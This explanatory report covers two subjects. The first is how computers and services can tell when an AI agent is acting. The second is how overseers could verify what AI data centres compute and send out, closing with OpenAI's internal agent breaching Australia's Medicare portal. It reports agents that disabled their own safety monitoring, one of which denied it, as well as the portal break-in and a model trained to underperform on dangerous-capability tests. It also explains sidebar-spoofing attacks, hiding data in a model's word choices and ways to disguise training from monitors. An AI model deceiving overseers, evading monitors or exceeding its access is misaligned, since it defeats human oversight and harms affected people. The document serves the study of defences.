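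When an agent calls a remote service, the computer sends an encrypted message much like any other program's. The service receives a request with a credential, such as an access token. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) points out that coding agents usually use whatever credentials they find on the developer's machine, so the service can't tell the agent's requests from the developer's. The agent may not even be running on the user's computer, in which case a lamp on that computer would have no agent activity to detect. Anthropic's *Get started with Claude in Chrome* describes sessions that a user can start in a browser and continue on a phone, because they belong to the user's account and not to one machine.

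In the last case, an agent drafts an email, and a person reads it and presses Send. The person deliberately presses a physical key to send words the agent wrote. Google's agent in the Chrome browser works this way too. 9to5Google reports that the user has to press the button to buy something or post on social media. An indicator that followed only the agent's clicks would therefore be off when the user made the purchase.

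Whether it is a mistake to treat an AI's action as a person's because a person approved it depends on who is reading the indicator. A bank wants to know whether a person authorised the payment, so approval is enough. Someone who receives a letter of condolence may care more about who wrote it. A physical key press also doesn't show that the person read what they approved, since a manager could approve fifty drafts without reading any of them.

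| Case | What hardware on the user's computer could detect | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| An agent moves the cursor | Clicks with no mouse or keyboard behind them | Whether a model, a script or an accessibility tool made them |
| An agent calls a remote service | Network traffic, if the agent runs on that computer | Who or what decided to send the request |
| A person approves an agent's draft | A real key press | Who wrote the draft and whether the person read it |

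### Signs in browsers and operating systems

The program that runs an AI agent has a record of which actions the model chose, so developers have that program, or the browser around it, display an indicator that the agent is acting. Several browsers and desktop apps had such indicators in 2026.

Chrome's agent feature, auto browse, opens a tab with a glow around it and a badge showing a cursor and a sparkle. A notice in the corner of the window shows that the feature is active, and a side panel lists each step, according to 9to5Google. The browsing history later marks the sites the agent visited, according to Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*. In *Meet Copilot Mode in Edge* (2025), Microsoft promises visual cues whenever its assistant, Copilot, is "taking an action, listening or viewing". One of these cues is a cursor icon on the tab where Copilot is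 working, according to Microsoft's help page for Edge.

OpenAI's browser, Atlas, covers the page with what the software developer Simon Willison called a "weird sparkle overlay effect" and shows buttons to stop the agent or take control. Claude in Chrome puts its tabs in a group with a separate colour. Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer from the CLI* describes a Mac notification that reads "Claude is using your computer · press Esc to stop". The notification appears the first time Claude uses the screen in each turn, and the software hides other apps until the turn ends.

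| Product | When a person has to step in |
|---|---|
| Chrome auto browse | Before a task starts, before the agent sends messages or submits forms, and to complete payments |
| Copilot in Edge | For purchases, bookings and emails, and on higher-risk sites such as banks |
| ChatGPT agent in Atlas | On certain sensitive sites, where the agent pauses until the user is watching |
| Claude Code on a Mac | Before Claude first uses each app in a session |

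Some of these prompts are more dependable than others. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) explains that Chrome checks each site against a fixed list of sensitive sites, such as banks, and asks the user before the agent opens one. This check doesn't depend on the model's judgement, so instructions hidden in a web page can't make the agent skip it. For other consequential steps, such as sending a message, Parker writes only that the agent "will try to pause", which depends partly on a model identifying the step as consequential.

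Google tells users that monitoring their tasks is the most important way to protect themselves, and that they are responsible for whatever the agent does, including unintended purchases. But its Ultra plan allows up to 200 tasks a day, several at a time, and users can visit other sites while the agent works. If each task took five minutes, watching all 200 would take almost 17 hours. Atlas makes better use of limited attention by pausing the agent on sensitive sites while the user is looking elsewhere, provided that the browser detects this correctly.

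Windows comes closer to solving the attribution problem. Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) sets the goal that an agent's actions should be "observable and distinguishable from those taken by a user". Each agent has its own account and works on a desktop separate from the user's. Microsoft's *Ignite 2025* (2025) introduced a separate Agent ID so that auditors can tell an agent's actions from the user's.

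Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (June 2026) describes sessions that separate an agent from the user's screen, clipboard, mouse and keyboard. This separation is meant to stop an agent from displaying fake windows or injecting input into the user's desktop. Windows attributes everything in the session to the agent's identity, so it doesn't have to determine whether the user or the agent made a particular click.

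This works only for agents that stay in their sessions. A program running under the user's account, or an agent in the user's browser, can still act as the user. The separation is also new and depends on the kernel. Microsoft's first release supports only sessions without an interactive desktop. InfoQ (2026) reports that Microsoft's documentation warns developers not to treat the containment profiles as security boundaries yet, and that filtering of outgoing traffic did not work yet.

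The Windows preview also had an accidental indicator. Users who tried to shut down the computer during a Copilot task could see the warning "Someone else is still using this PC." Microsoft lists this as a known issue, although the warning described what was happening fairly accurately.

### The imitation sidebars

Many browsers put their AI assistant in a sidebar next to the page. In 2025 the browser security company SquareX showed that a malicious browser extension could fake this sidebar. SecurityWeek's *AI Sidebar Spoofing Puts ChatGPT Atlas, Perplexity Comet and Other Browsers* reports that the replica looked identical to the real one. It used a language model to answer ordinary questions, so it also behaved like the real one, but it added harmful steps to its answers when somebody asked for certain kinds of instructions.

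SquareX's *AI Sidebar Spoofing* gives three examples of the attack. A user who asked how to sell cryptocurrency received a link to a fake login page. Another user, who wanted a file-sharing site, was sent to the attacker's site, which then obtained access to the user's email and stored files. In the third example, the installation instructions were correct except for one altered line, which gave the attacker control of the computer. SquareX demonstrated the attack on Perplexity's Comet browser and found that it also worked on Brave, Edge and Firefox. SecurityWeek reports a demonstration on Atlas too.

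SquareX sells protection against such extensions, and the attack it demonstrated works only if the victim installs one and then follows its advice. But many popular extensions request the same permissions, so a careful user would have little reason to be suspicious.

In this demonstration, the user saw an assistant that wasn't there, whereas somebody hiding an agent would want to remove the sign. But the demonstration shows that a familiar design is no evidence of which program drew it. Signs inside the page area, such as Atlas's overlay, are easier to imitate than a badge on the tab strip, because extensions and websites can draw freely in the page but not on the browser's own controls. Malware that controls the whole computer can imitate both.

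A light that showed when an agent was acting would not have helped the victims SquareX describes, because they carried out the harmful steps themselves. SecurityWeek similarly points out that preventing Atlas's agent from downloading files or installing extensions does little good if an attacker persuades a person to do it.

### Where hardware could help

According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), agents running on OpenAI's models weakened the company's internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks, and one later denied it. An agent should therefore not be able to alter or disable a signal meant to expose its activity. Hardware could help prevent this in at least three ways.

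Hardware could distinguish physical key presses from input generated by software. An isolated component between the keyboard and the operating system could mark each key press that came from the keyboard, so that software could not pass off its own input as typing. The mark would be evidence that somebody touched the keyboard, but unmarked input could still come from a person. Someone who controls a computer by voice or eye movement generates all their input through software, and a service that blocked unmarked input as an agent's would wrongly lock them out.

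The mark can also wrongly identify input as physical. Brocker and Checkoway made a webcam act as a keyboard, and a computer would count that webcam's keystrokes as physical input. A laptop could accept marks only from its built-in keyboard, but that would exclude everyone who plugs in another one.

Login hardware already provides a narrower version of this signal. A passkey is a login key that replaces a password, often kept in secure hardware on a phone or computer. When someone signs in with one, the signed response can indicate that a person was present, for instance because they touched a sensor. That indication covers only the login, not the hours of activity that follow, when an agent may be using the same account.

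Hardware could also protect part of the screen, as it does for Apple's exclave dot. It is harder to decide what would turn on an equivalent dot for agents, because there is no agent sensor whose output a controller could hold back. Agents that work through the screen, such as Claude and Copilot, do need pictures of it, so an isolated component could show a dot whenever a program copied the display. This dot would have revealed that TheftTrack was capturing screen images. But it would also come on during every video call with a shared screen, and it would not come on for an agent that worked only through connectors.

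The third option is to give the agent its own key, held in hardware, and have it sign its actions. The agent sends the signature with each request, so a remote service can check it. This suits an agent that has no screen and may be running in a data centre, where users would not see a lamp.

### Agent Authenticator

Ganesan, an independent researcher, published Agent Authenticator, the most detailed design of this kind, in November 2026. It adapts passkeys to software that can't provide a fingerprint. With a passkey, the browser determines which site the key is for, so a fake site can't trick the user into using it there. Agent Authenticator gives that job to the runtime, the program that launches the agent and manages its connections. The design treats the agent itself as untrusted, and a separate program, the authenticator, holds the keys in secure hardware.

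Before the agent can use a service, the authenticator creates a key that works only for that service. It then shows a person a plain-language version of a mandate, which lists what the agent may do, where, until when, and which actions need fresh approval. The person signs the mandate with their own passkey. After that, a request goes as follows:

1. The agent asks to do something, such as publish a software package.
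2. The runtime takes the service's address from the live connection, so a misled agent can't name a different one.
3. The authenticator checks the action against the mandate and refuses if it isn't covered.
4. If the mandate calls for approval, the authenticator sends a summary of that one action to the person's phone or computer, where they approve it with their passkey.
5. The authenticator signs the request, together with a one-time number from the service and a counter that exposes copied keys.
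6. The service checks everything and grants access for a short time.

Each signed request has two flags in place of a passkey's record that a person was present. One means that the agent is acting within its mandate, and the other means that a person approved this specific action. When a person approves a draft written by an agent, the service can see that the agent made the request and the person agreed to it, so it doesn't have to treat only one of them as the actor.

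The request also includes a rating, from 0 to 3, of how well the hardware protects the key. An ordinary laptop would typically reach level 2, with the key in dedicated hardware but the surrounding software exposed. Level 3 requires a trusted execution environment that isolates the agent's code as well, and attestation of the program that runs it.

The authenticator records every request it signs or refuses, and links the records so that nobody can remove one unnoticed. Each service receives part of this chain with the request, which gives outsiders their own evidence of what the record contained. An administrator can still switch the authenticator off, but that leaves a gap in the records, so Ganesan calls them tamper-evident rather than tamper-proof. Edits to local files need no credential and never pass through the authenticator, so the runtime has to report them, and they are marked in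 the records as reported only by the runtime.

Ganesan compared the design with five incidents from 2025 and 2026 and judged that it would have blocked three and contained two. In one incident, malicious software packages collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines. Hardware keys would have left nothing on the disk to collect. These are Ganesan's judgements about his own design, which nobody has tested because he has not yet built a full version.

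He also identifies a more basic weakness, which is that most desktop operating systems can't attest which process, or running program, requested a signature. The authenticator tries to establish this by checking which program started which, and signs only for programs it launched, but an attacker with administrator rights can defeat that check because it is ordinary software. The hardware then proves that a particular laptop's key signed the request, but not whether the agent or malware on the same laptop requested the signature. Ganesan suggests running agents in small virtual machines that have their own attestation. Approval on the person's own device remains a second barrier for high-risk actions, although he acknowledges that people may tire of the prompts and approve without reading.

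A valid signature shows that a request came through the agent's credential, but even with stronger attestation, a missing signature wouldn't show that a person made the request. The agents in Edge and Atlas can use sites where the user is already signed in, and if a site accepts that login, the agent's requests appear to come from the user. To tell them apart, services would have to stop accepting ordinary logins for the actions they care about, which is a long way off. Ganesan cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source servers that connect agents to tools, in which 53 percent relied on fixed keys or tokens.

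In *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, Nguyen and Husain (2026) tested a related scheme, though only in a software simulation. Each agent signs its requests, and the receiving organisation also checks that the agent's model, tools and standing instructions match the approved ones. With every check turned on, the share of attacks stopped rose from 43 to 84 percent. The configuration check stopped every attempt to secretly replace the model, all of which succeeded without it. However, the checks ran inside the same program as the agents and did not use signed hardware reports. The results therefore show the value of comparing configurations, but provide little evidence about whether the scheme would catch an operator who lies about them.

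### Marker lamps on automated cars

The turquoise lamp on some automated cars is the closest thing on the road to a light showing that an AI agent is acting. SAE International, an engineering standards body, published a recommended practice for these marker lamps, J3134, in 2019. SAE chose blue-green because drivers would not confuse it with brake lights, turn signals or emergency vehicles.

In December 2023 Mercedes-Benz announced that California and Nevada would let it use lamps that show a car is driving itself. The lamps were for cars with Drive Pilot, a system that drives in slow motorway traffic while the person behind the wheel does something else. California allowed them on test cars and Nevada on production cars from the 2026 model year, but neither permission made them mandatory.

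Mercedes-Benz's turquoise lamps follow the state of the driving system, so the carmaker's software controls them. Mercedes-Benz said the lamps let other road users see that the car is driving itself and let police tell whether the driver is allowed to look away. The second use gives drivers a motive to fake the signal, since a turquoise lamp bought online could make it look as if they were allowed to use a phone at the wheel.

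Research gives only modest support for the lamps, and neither of the following studies shows that they prevent accidents. In a video experiment, Faas, Mathis and Baumann (2020) found that people felt more positive about a self-driving car that displayed its status than about one that displayed nothing. But when Rothenbücher and colleagues (2016) disguised a driver as a car seat, most pedestrians crossed in front of the apparently driverless car as they would in front of any other, relying on how it moved.

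A car is also a much easier case than a computer, because it has one steering wheel and control passes from the person to the machine at a definite moment. Even so, somebody has to decide what counts as the machine driving. Several Chinese carmakers have fitted turquoise lamps that come on with driver assistance, when the human is still responsible for the car. On a computer, a person may be typing in one window while several agents work in others. The closest equivalent to a handover is a setting such as "Full control" in Claude's desktop app, in which Claude takes over the whole screen.

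### The case for a hardware agent light

Someone who wants computers to have a hardware light for agents, comparable to the one for the camera, has to defend five claims:

1. People need to know when an agent is acting.
2. Signs drawn by ordinary software aren't good enough.
3. An agent's activity leaves a trace that hardware can distinguish from other activity.
4. The maker can keep the trace and the light beyond the agent's control.
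5. Somebody who sees the light can do something useful about it.

The first claim is plausible for someone who uses an agent twice a week. For someone whose agents run all day, the light would always be on, and they would stop noticing it, as with any permanent indicator. They need to know what the agents are doing, which a step-by-step log or a prompt before a payment can show but a light can't.

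Supporters can cite SquareX's sidebars and Predator's hidden dots in defence of the second. But an attacker who controls the computer doesn't need an AI agent to misuse it. An ordinary script can send files or move money, and an agent light would correctly stay off while it did. The light would mainly protect people from an agent they had installed themselves that exceeded its instructions or came under someone else's influence. This danger is real, but narrower than the one a camera light addresses, because a camera light comes on for any program that uses the camera.

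The argument fails at the third claim. In each of the three cases, the trace on the user's computer was ambiguous or absent. The processor's power use is ambiguous too, and many agents use models that run in a data centre. A maker could avoid the problem by defining an agent mode, such as a separate session with its own access to the screen and input, and lighting the lamp whenever that session was open. Hardware could enforce this in much the same way as it isolates the camera. The light would then be a useful and verifiable sign that the agent session is open, but it would cover only agents that use the session.

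That limit also weakens the fourth claim. An agent doesn't have to tamper with a well-protected lamp if it can do the same work by a route the lamp doesn't monitor, such as a connector or a cloud computer. It may do this without intending to avoid the lamp, since Claude already prefers connectors because they are faster and more reliable. The computer's owner may also want the lamp to stay dark. An employee who passes off an agent's work as their own has the same reason to hide the activity as someone who films secretly with smart glasses, and could use a second computer that has no lamp.

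A user at the computer who sees the light could stop the agent if the light came with a physical control that worked without the agent's cooperation. The Esc key in Claude Code is a software version of such a control, and Anthropic made sure that the key press goes only to the stop function. But Anthropic advertises that Claude keeps working while the user is away, and an agent can send an email before anyone reaches the keyboard. The people most affected may be the email's recipients, or a company whose service the agent is using. They will never see the light, so a signed statement attached to the message or request would be more useful to them.

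## Showing overseers what an AI data centre computes and sends out

Network sockets usually have a small light that flickers when data passes through them. An overseer could put a similar light on the cable that connects an AI data centre to the internet, and make it follow the signal in the cable so that no software could turn it off. The light would show that data was moving, but not what the data was or whether anyone had authorised the transfer, so exfiltration would look the same as ordinary service.

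A meter that measured how much data leaves the data centre would be more useful for detecting large transfers than small ones. The weights of a large AI model might take up a terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. Sending them takes about 2.2 hours at one gigabit per second, and about 93 days at one megabit per second. A 16-character password is 128 bits and takes less than a thousandth of a second to send at either speed.

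A slow connection therefore gives an overseer time to catch the theft of a model but not of a password. It would also make the data centre nearly useless for serving customers. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) assumes that one AI chip can produce 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per second, and that a chat service sends each token in about 200 bytes of formatted text. On those figures, a connection of one megabit per second could carry less than a third of a single chip's output.

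With a fast connection, the theft of a model is hard to spot among legitimate traffic. By the same figures, a data centre with 100,000 chips would send out about 3,500 terabytes a day, so a stolen one-terabyte model would add only 0.03 percent. The estimate is deliberately high, but a terabyte would still be hard to notice in a tenth of that traffic. Overseers can also learn little from the traffic about what the chips are doing. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), the distinctive traffic of AI training stays on the data centre's internal network, and external traffic is at best a weak signal.

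### Fingerprinting all the traffic

In June 2026, Cankaya and colleagues proposed a way to check what the data was as well as how much of it there was. They would put a network tap, a device that copies or measures the traffic passing through a cable, on every cable between the data centre and the outside world. The system would work like this:

1. All traffic passes through a gateway. The gateway overwrites any part of a packet's labelling that could carry a hidden message, and releases packets on a fixed schedule so that their timing can't carry one either.
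2. A processor computes a hash of the packets' contents and sends only the hash to the overseer, who records when it arrived.
3. The data centre's operator stores the contents.
4. Later, the overseer picks some of the hashes and challenges the operator to account for them. The operator sends the matching data to a secure facility, which repeats the computation and checks that the result has the same hash.

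The overseer has the hashes before the challenge, so the operator can't substitute a more innocent-looking record. The overseer never sees the data itself.

Checking a small random sample is enough to catch an operator who misreports regularly. If a fraction *p* of the records is false, the chance that *k* random checks find at least one false record is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 checks have a 96 percent chance of finding a false one, however many records there are.

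Random checks are much worse at finding a single false record. At the highest rate that Cankaya and colleagues consider, the data centre would produce about 6.3 quadrillion hashes a year. The chance that 3,200 checks include one particular hash is about one in two trillion. The stored hashes would still be useful if the overseer knew from other evidence which minute to examine.

Neither side has to trust a processor that the other supplied. The design uses passive optical splitters, which divide the light in a fibre into two copies and contain no processor to reprogram. One splitter gives the operator a copy of everything sent to the overseer, so the operator can confirm that it consists only of hashes. Another lets the overseer check that the operator's equipment hasn't changed the hashes. Both sides also contribute to the random numbers that the gateway writes into the packets, so neither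 can choose them.

### What the gateway can't close

The proposal assumes that data can leave the data centre only through the gateway. Cankaya and colleagues leave it to others to guard the building and design the secure facility that repeats the computations. They aim to keep the results of hidden work from leaving the data centre, but they don't try to stop that work from running inside. They plan separate taps for the internal network.

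The largest remaining gap is in the AI model's answers, because data can be hidden in a language model's random choice of words. Repeating the computation exposes most of this, but Cankaya and colleagues estimate that about a tenth of a bit per token could still get through. At worst, if the attacker controls every answer the data centre gives, 200,000 chips running at full capacity could leak 40 megabits per second, enough to send a terabyte in less than three days. Software that makes a model produce exactly the same output every time would close most of the gap, and the AI company DeepSeek has published some.

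Another gap in the design would let through only about a thousand bits a day. At that rate, a terabyte would take some 22 million years to leak, but the 16-character password would take about three hours. Like a slow cable, the gateway therefore protects large secrets far better than small ones.

An AI data centre with 100,000 chips would send out at most 1,260 petabytes of data a year. Storing it all would take about €22.5 million worth of hard drives, less than 1 percent of the data centre's cost. This estimate leaves out servers, electricity and backup copies, but it also assumes very wasteful formatting, and compression could reduce it a great deal.

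Cankaya and colleagues have only simulated the gateway in software. The simulation handled 39 megabits per second, whereas a single cable at the edge of a data centre typically carries 100 gigabits per second. They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. Most of the parts already exist. For example, the German stock exchange uses dozens of comparable taps to record exactly when trades happen.

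### Guarantee processors and sealed enclosures

Another proposal would put the check next to each AI chip. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a device called a flexHEG, which has two main parts.

The first is a guarantee processor, an extra processor that sits between the AI chip and everything else. It can read all the data and instructions going to and from the chip, and can encrypt and sign data. Suppose a company has agreed to limit the computation it uses to train a model. Each guarantee processor could count its own chip's share, and together they could sign a statement for the regulator that the total was within the limit, without revealing the exact amount or anything else about the model. This statement would describe what the chips had done with the software they loaded, whereas ordinary remote attestation only identifies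 the software.

The second part is a tamper-proof enclosure around the AI chip, its memory and the guarantee processor. If the enclosure detects an intrusion, it erases the secrets stored on both chips, including the key for signing statements. Without that key, the hardware can no longer produce a valid statement. The owner could also choose a version that destroys the AI chip by blowing many microscopic fuses. The erasing circuit is separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

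The enclosure would address the main weakness of current trusted execution environments because it would surround the connection between processor and memory, which the cheap attacks of 2025 exploited. Its protection would then depend on detecting an intrusion before the intruder reached the key. Meta's smart glasses have a similar problem, but an owner who defeats their tamper detection gets a working camera. An intruder who triggers the flexHEG's enclosure loses the key permanently, even if they close the case again.

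A false alarm caused by a faulty sensor or a clumsy repair would be expensive for an honest owner, who could lose the use of a chip. Designers of smart glasses also have to balance false alarms against missed tampering, but a chip that has erased its key can't recover from a false alarm the way glasses can when somebody brushes hair off the sensor.

The guarantee processor could also enforce rules, for example by blocking the chip unless the owner installs a firmware update every three months. Whoever writes the rules could then shut down other people's chips. Petrie and colleagues say this power could belong to anyone from the chip's owner to a group of states that must agree. An overseer who only wants information doesn't need this power, and operators would more readily accept a device without it.

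Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of the design is feasible. They warn that early versions may have weaker security and support only simple rules. Even a perfect version would have trouble verifying some claims. For example, a company might train a model to do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, and the device would accurately report the low score.

### Six layers of verification

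Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, set out where such devices would fit in a larger system. They ask how states could check each other's compliance with rules on AI, and concentrate on work that uses thousands of AI chips for several months. They interviewed 18 experts and describe six layers of evidence:

| Layer | Where the evidence comes from | Main weakness |
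|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | The chip's own records and signed reports | The overseer may not trust the chip's supplier |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware around the chip |
| Analogue sensors | Physical measurements, such as power use | Unsolved technical problems; needs separate trusted computers |
| Whistleblower programmes | Employees who come forward | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
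| Interviews | Employees' answers to questions | Employees may lie without being caught |
| National intelligence | Spying, including on communications | Hostile, and hard for third parties to check |

Remote attestation belongs in the first layer. Baker and colleagues give flexHEGs as an example of the second, because a guarantee processor intercepts the data going to and from a chip. Traffic fingerprinting also uses network taps, but at the edge of the data centre instead of between chips. Overseers would therefore get evidence about what left the building from the gateway and about what ran inside it from the guarantee processors.

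According to Baker and colleagues, the layers are largely independent, and any one of them could verify compliance alone if states built it fully. That is a strong claim for the three hardware layers, which all need a list of sites and somebody to guard each one, so none of them can reveal a data centre the overseer doesn't know about. Measuring electricity use from outside doesn't establish whether a site is an AI data centre either. *How to Catch a GPU* puts the consumption of 10,000 advanced AI chips at about 10 megawatts, and other large facilities use as much.

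Baker and colleagues list verifying that there are no hidden data centres as a separate goal. Employees and intelligence agencies are better placed than sensors to meet it. Whistleblower programmes also need no new technology, while people will probably still be able to get around the hardware layers until researchers make substantial progress.

### Recognising training from electric current

Training a model means repeatedly adjusting its weights, and inference means using the finished model to answer requests. An agreement might limit training but not inference, so an overseer would need to tell them apart. In 2026, several research teams tried to distinguish the two without looking at the data or the software.

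In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200, an AI chip used in data centres. The probe senses changes in current from outside the cable, much as TickTock sensed a laptop's microphone through its case. They made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 other workloads. A classifier sorted the recordings into training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy on models it had not been trained on. Training was easiest to recognise when the chip updated the model's weights.

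They also recorded training disguised in four ways, each of which slowed it by 28 to 69 percent. They tested the detector on each disguise after giving it examples of only the other three. It caught at least 99 percent of the training under three of the disguises and 48 to 88 percent under the fourth. Adding a rule aimed at the weight update raised detection under the fourth to at least 98 percent. Gargiulo and Kulp point out that they used a single chip and tried only a few disguises. The method also needs physical access to the hardware and probably a permanent presence on site.

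Chips already take some measurements that can indicate what they are computing. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used nine readings that Nvidia chips report as standard, including power, temperature and memory use, collected once a second. Across 1,404 runs on nine chip models, their classifier distinguished training from other workloads with 98.2 percent accuracy. On the hardest disguised workloads, its accuracy fell to between 43 and 87 percent.

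This study covered far more hardware than the current probe did, and the method needs no new sensor. But the operator's software collects the readings and could report false ones, so without further protection they are no more trustworthy than the ThinkPad X230's camera light. Rahman and Tajdari acknowledge that their results hold against an operator who owns the hardware only if some protected mechanism, which would have to be part of the chip, prevents false reporting.

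The classifier also wrongly identified 3.06 percent of other work as training. At that rate, a single check of a data centre with 10,000 chips doing only permitted work would flag about 300 of them. An overseer could raise the alarm threshold, but would then miss more real training.

### Loud and silent failures

Both classifiers learned from examples of training. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) instead had the operator declare what the chip would be doing, recorded the current during that work, and treated any current that looked different as suspect. With this method, the overseer doesn't need to predict how somebody might disguise training.

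Kimpson tested this on one H200 with 23.4 hours of recordings. In a continuous test lasting most of a day, the monitor detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference, usually within about three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for almost all of that time. The chip answered requests for only 28 minutes. The monitor raised no false alarms during those minutes, but the true rate while the chip is answering requests could be as high as six an hour.

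An alarm means only that the chip did something undeclared. The monitor reacted to undeclared scientific calculations just as it did to training, so inspectors would have to find out which had set it off. Those checks are reasonable if the agreement requires operators to declare everything, but they would be a nuisance in a data centre whose customers run whatever they like.

When Kimpson left idle time out of the recordings, the monitor treated an idle chip as suspicious, and its alarm was on for 99.97 percent of the chip's idle time. Kimpson calls this a loud failure because the overseer can't miss it.

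A slightly different mistake made the monitor fail without raising any alarms. The monitor learned from one set of recordings, and a second set determined how unusual the current had to be to trigger an alarm. When idle time was in the second set but not the first, the idle chip looked so unusual that the threshold rose above the level of real training. The monitor then raised no false alarms but missed all 188 episodes. Kimpson concludes that a lack of alarms is no evidence that a monitor works.

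An overseer can test a monitor by running some training on purpose. The working monitor flagged all of this training, and the faulty one flagged 0.17 percent. A monitor with a subtler fault can pass this test but miss training that looks more like the declared work. Kimpson therefore recommends using test cases that are hard to distinguish from the declared work, and having the overseer witness the original recordings.

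The experiment used one chip and a very small model with 168 million weights. The disguises didn't adapt to the detector, though a determined operator's would. A commercial data centre would have many more kinds of declared work to record, and nobody has measured how that would change the accuracy or the cost.

### Measuring the whole building

Putting a single meter on a large data centre's power supply would be simpler than clamping a probe to every chip. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) examines what such a meter could reveal. In large training runs, thousands of chips compute together and then pause to exchange results about once a second, so the building's power use rises and falls with them.

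Their detector follows this rhythm even when it drifts. It found at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, from five minutes of data and a meter that needed to take only two readings a second. But all the data came from a simulation, and the researchers had to design the inference part themselves. The detector also responds to any non-training load with a similar rhythm.

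Measuring how much computation took place is harder than recognising what kind it was. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), by the same three researchers, combines a mathematical model with measurements of Nvidia A100 chips. Calculations need widely different amounts of energy, so the same electricity use can correspond to very different amounts of work. In the worst case, a power meter can't rule out hidden work as large as the machine's whole declared capacity.

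The limit is much tighter, about 6 percent of capacity, if the overseer can repeat the declared work on trusted hardware and several other conditions hold. One condition is that the overseer knows how fast the chip's clock was running, which no current method can establish from outside. Power measurements are therefore better for supplementing other evidence than for counting computation.

### Secrecy, cost and trust

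Operators will object that monitoring exposes their customers' secrets. Traffic fingerprinting is designed to avoid this by giving the overseer only hashes. An overseer could still work out a very short message by hashing every likely one and looking for a match, so Cankaya and colleagues advise hashing longer stretches of text together.

The operator's stored copy is a bigger concern. To answer challenges, the operator has to keep everything its customers sent and received for as long as the agreement requires. An operator that now deletes its customers' conversations would have to stop, and the archive would be a target for thieves and court orders. A shorter retention period would reduce the risk, but it would also give the overseer less time to discover that something needed checking.

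Sensors can also reveal secrets. Gargiulo and Kulp note that other researchers have used a chip's physical emissions to recover the design of AI models and the text users typed. But Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier worked nearly as well when it used only one of every 256 readings. An overseer could install a sensor that takes only as many readings as the classifier needs, which should make the sensor less useful for spying.

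Cost is a weaker objection for the largest data centres, at least for taps and sensors, which Baker and colleagues say operators could add to existing chips. Trusted computers for repeating work and inspectors on site might cost more than the devices. Insecure chips might also need replacing if the overseer relied on their built-in features. A university with a few dozen chips would struggle to justify these costs, which is one reason to confine the rules to large projects.

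A single unmonitored cable could make the fingerprinting system useless, however well the gateway worked. Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge this and add that data can also leave a building without a cable. Because the operator controls the site and may have built it, inspectors would have to keep watching the building after searching it. A building designed with few connections would be easier to check than one that has accumulated them over years.

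The last objection is that rivals have to trust the same device. A regulator can choose the equipment for a company in its own country, but two hostile states can't agree on it as easily, because each will suspect that a device the other made contains a secret flaw. Petrie and colleagues propose publishing the entire design and having all parties monitor the supply chain. Someone must still confirm that the finished chip matches the design, which Baker and colleagues list as an open research problem.

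Fingerprinting has the advantage that nobody has to inspect the inside of a chip, because each side supplies its own processors and uses the splitters to check the other's. However, it covers only traffic through the gateway, whereas a guarantee processor could certify the computation itself.

### The Medicare breach

Detecting an event does little for the people affected if nobody tells them. In June 2026, an AI agent that OpenAI was using internally broke into a data portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on documents released to the Australian parliament.

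The agent had been asked to research medical spending and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from another government body, then got into the portal and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI told the government it had found no evidence of access to patients' records or personal information.

| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the breach |
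|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaches the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the breach by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff see the email | 84 |
| 19 September | The news has reached the Prime Minister's office | 92 |

Better monitoring could have shortened only the first 54 days. OpenAI found the breach by looking back through "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", so it already had the evidence but needed a reason to search the right part. A network light would not have helped, because the agent's job involved visiting websites. Fingerprinting would have preserved proof of what the agent sent, but someone would still have had to find those requests and recognise them as a break-in.

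For the next 29 days, the Australian government did not know about the breach, though OpenAI did. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), the company says it wanted to finish investigating so that it could give a detailed account, and that it should have shared its early findings sooner. It eventually wrote to an address meant for tip-offs from the public, which the agency checked once a day.

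Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described the direct effects as minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". In November his government announced plans for an AI safety regulator, which could penalise companies that don't "rapidly" report cybersecurity incidents. A reporting duty addresses the 29 days, which no sensor in OpenAI's data centres could have shortened. It wouldn't have affected the nine days between the news reaching the agency's inbox and reaching the Prime Minister's office.
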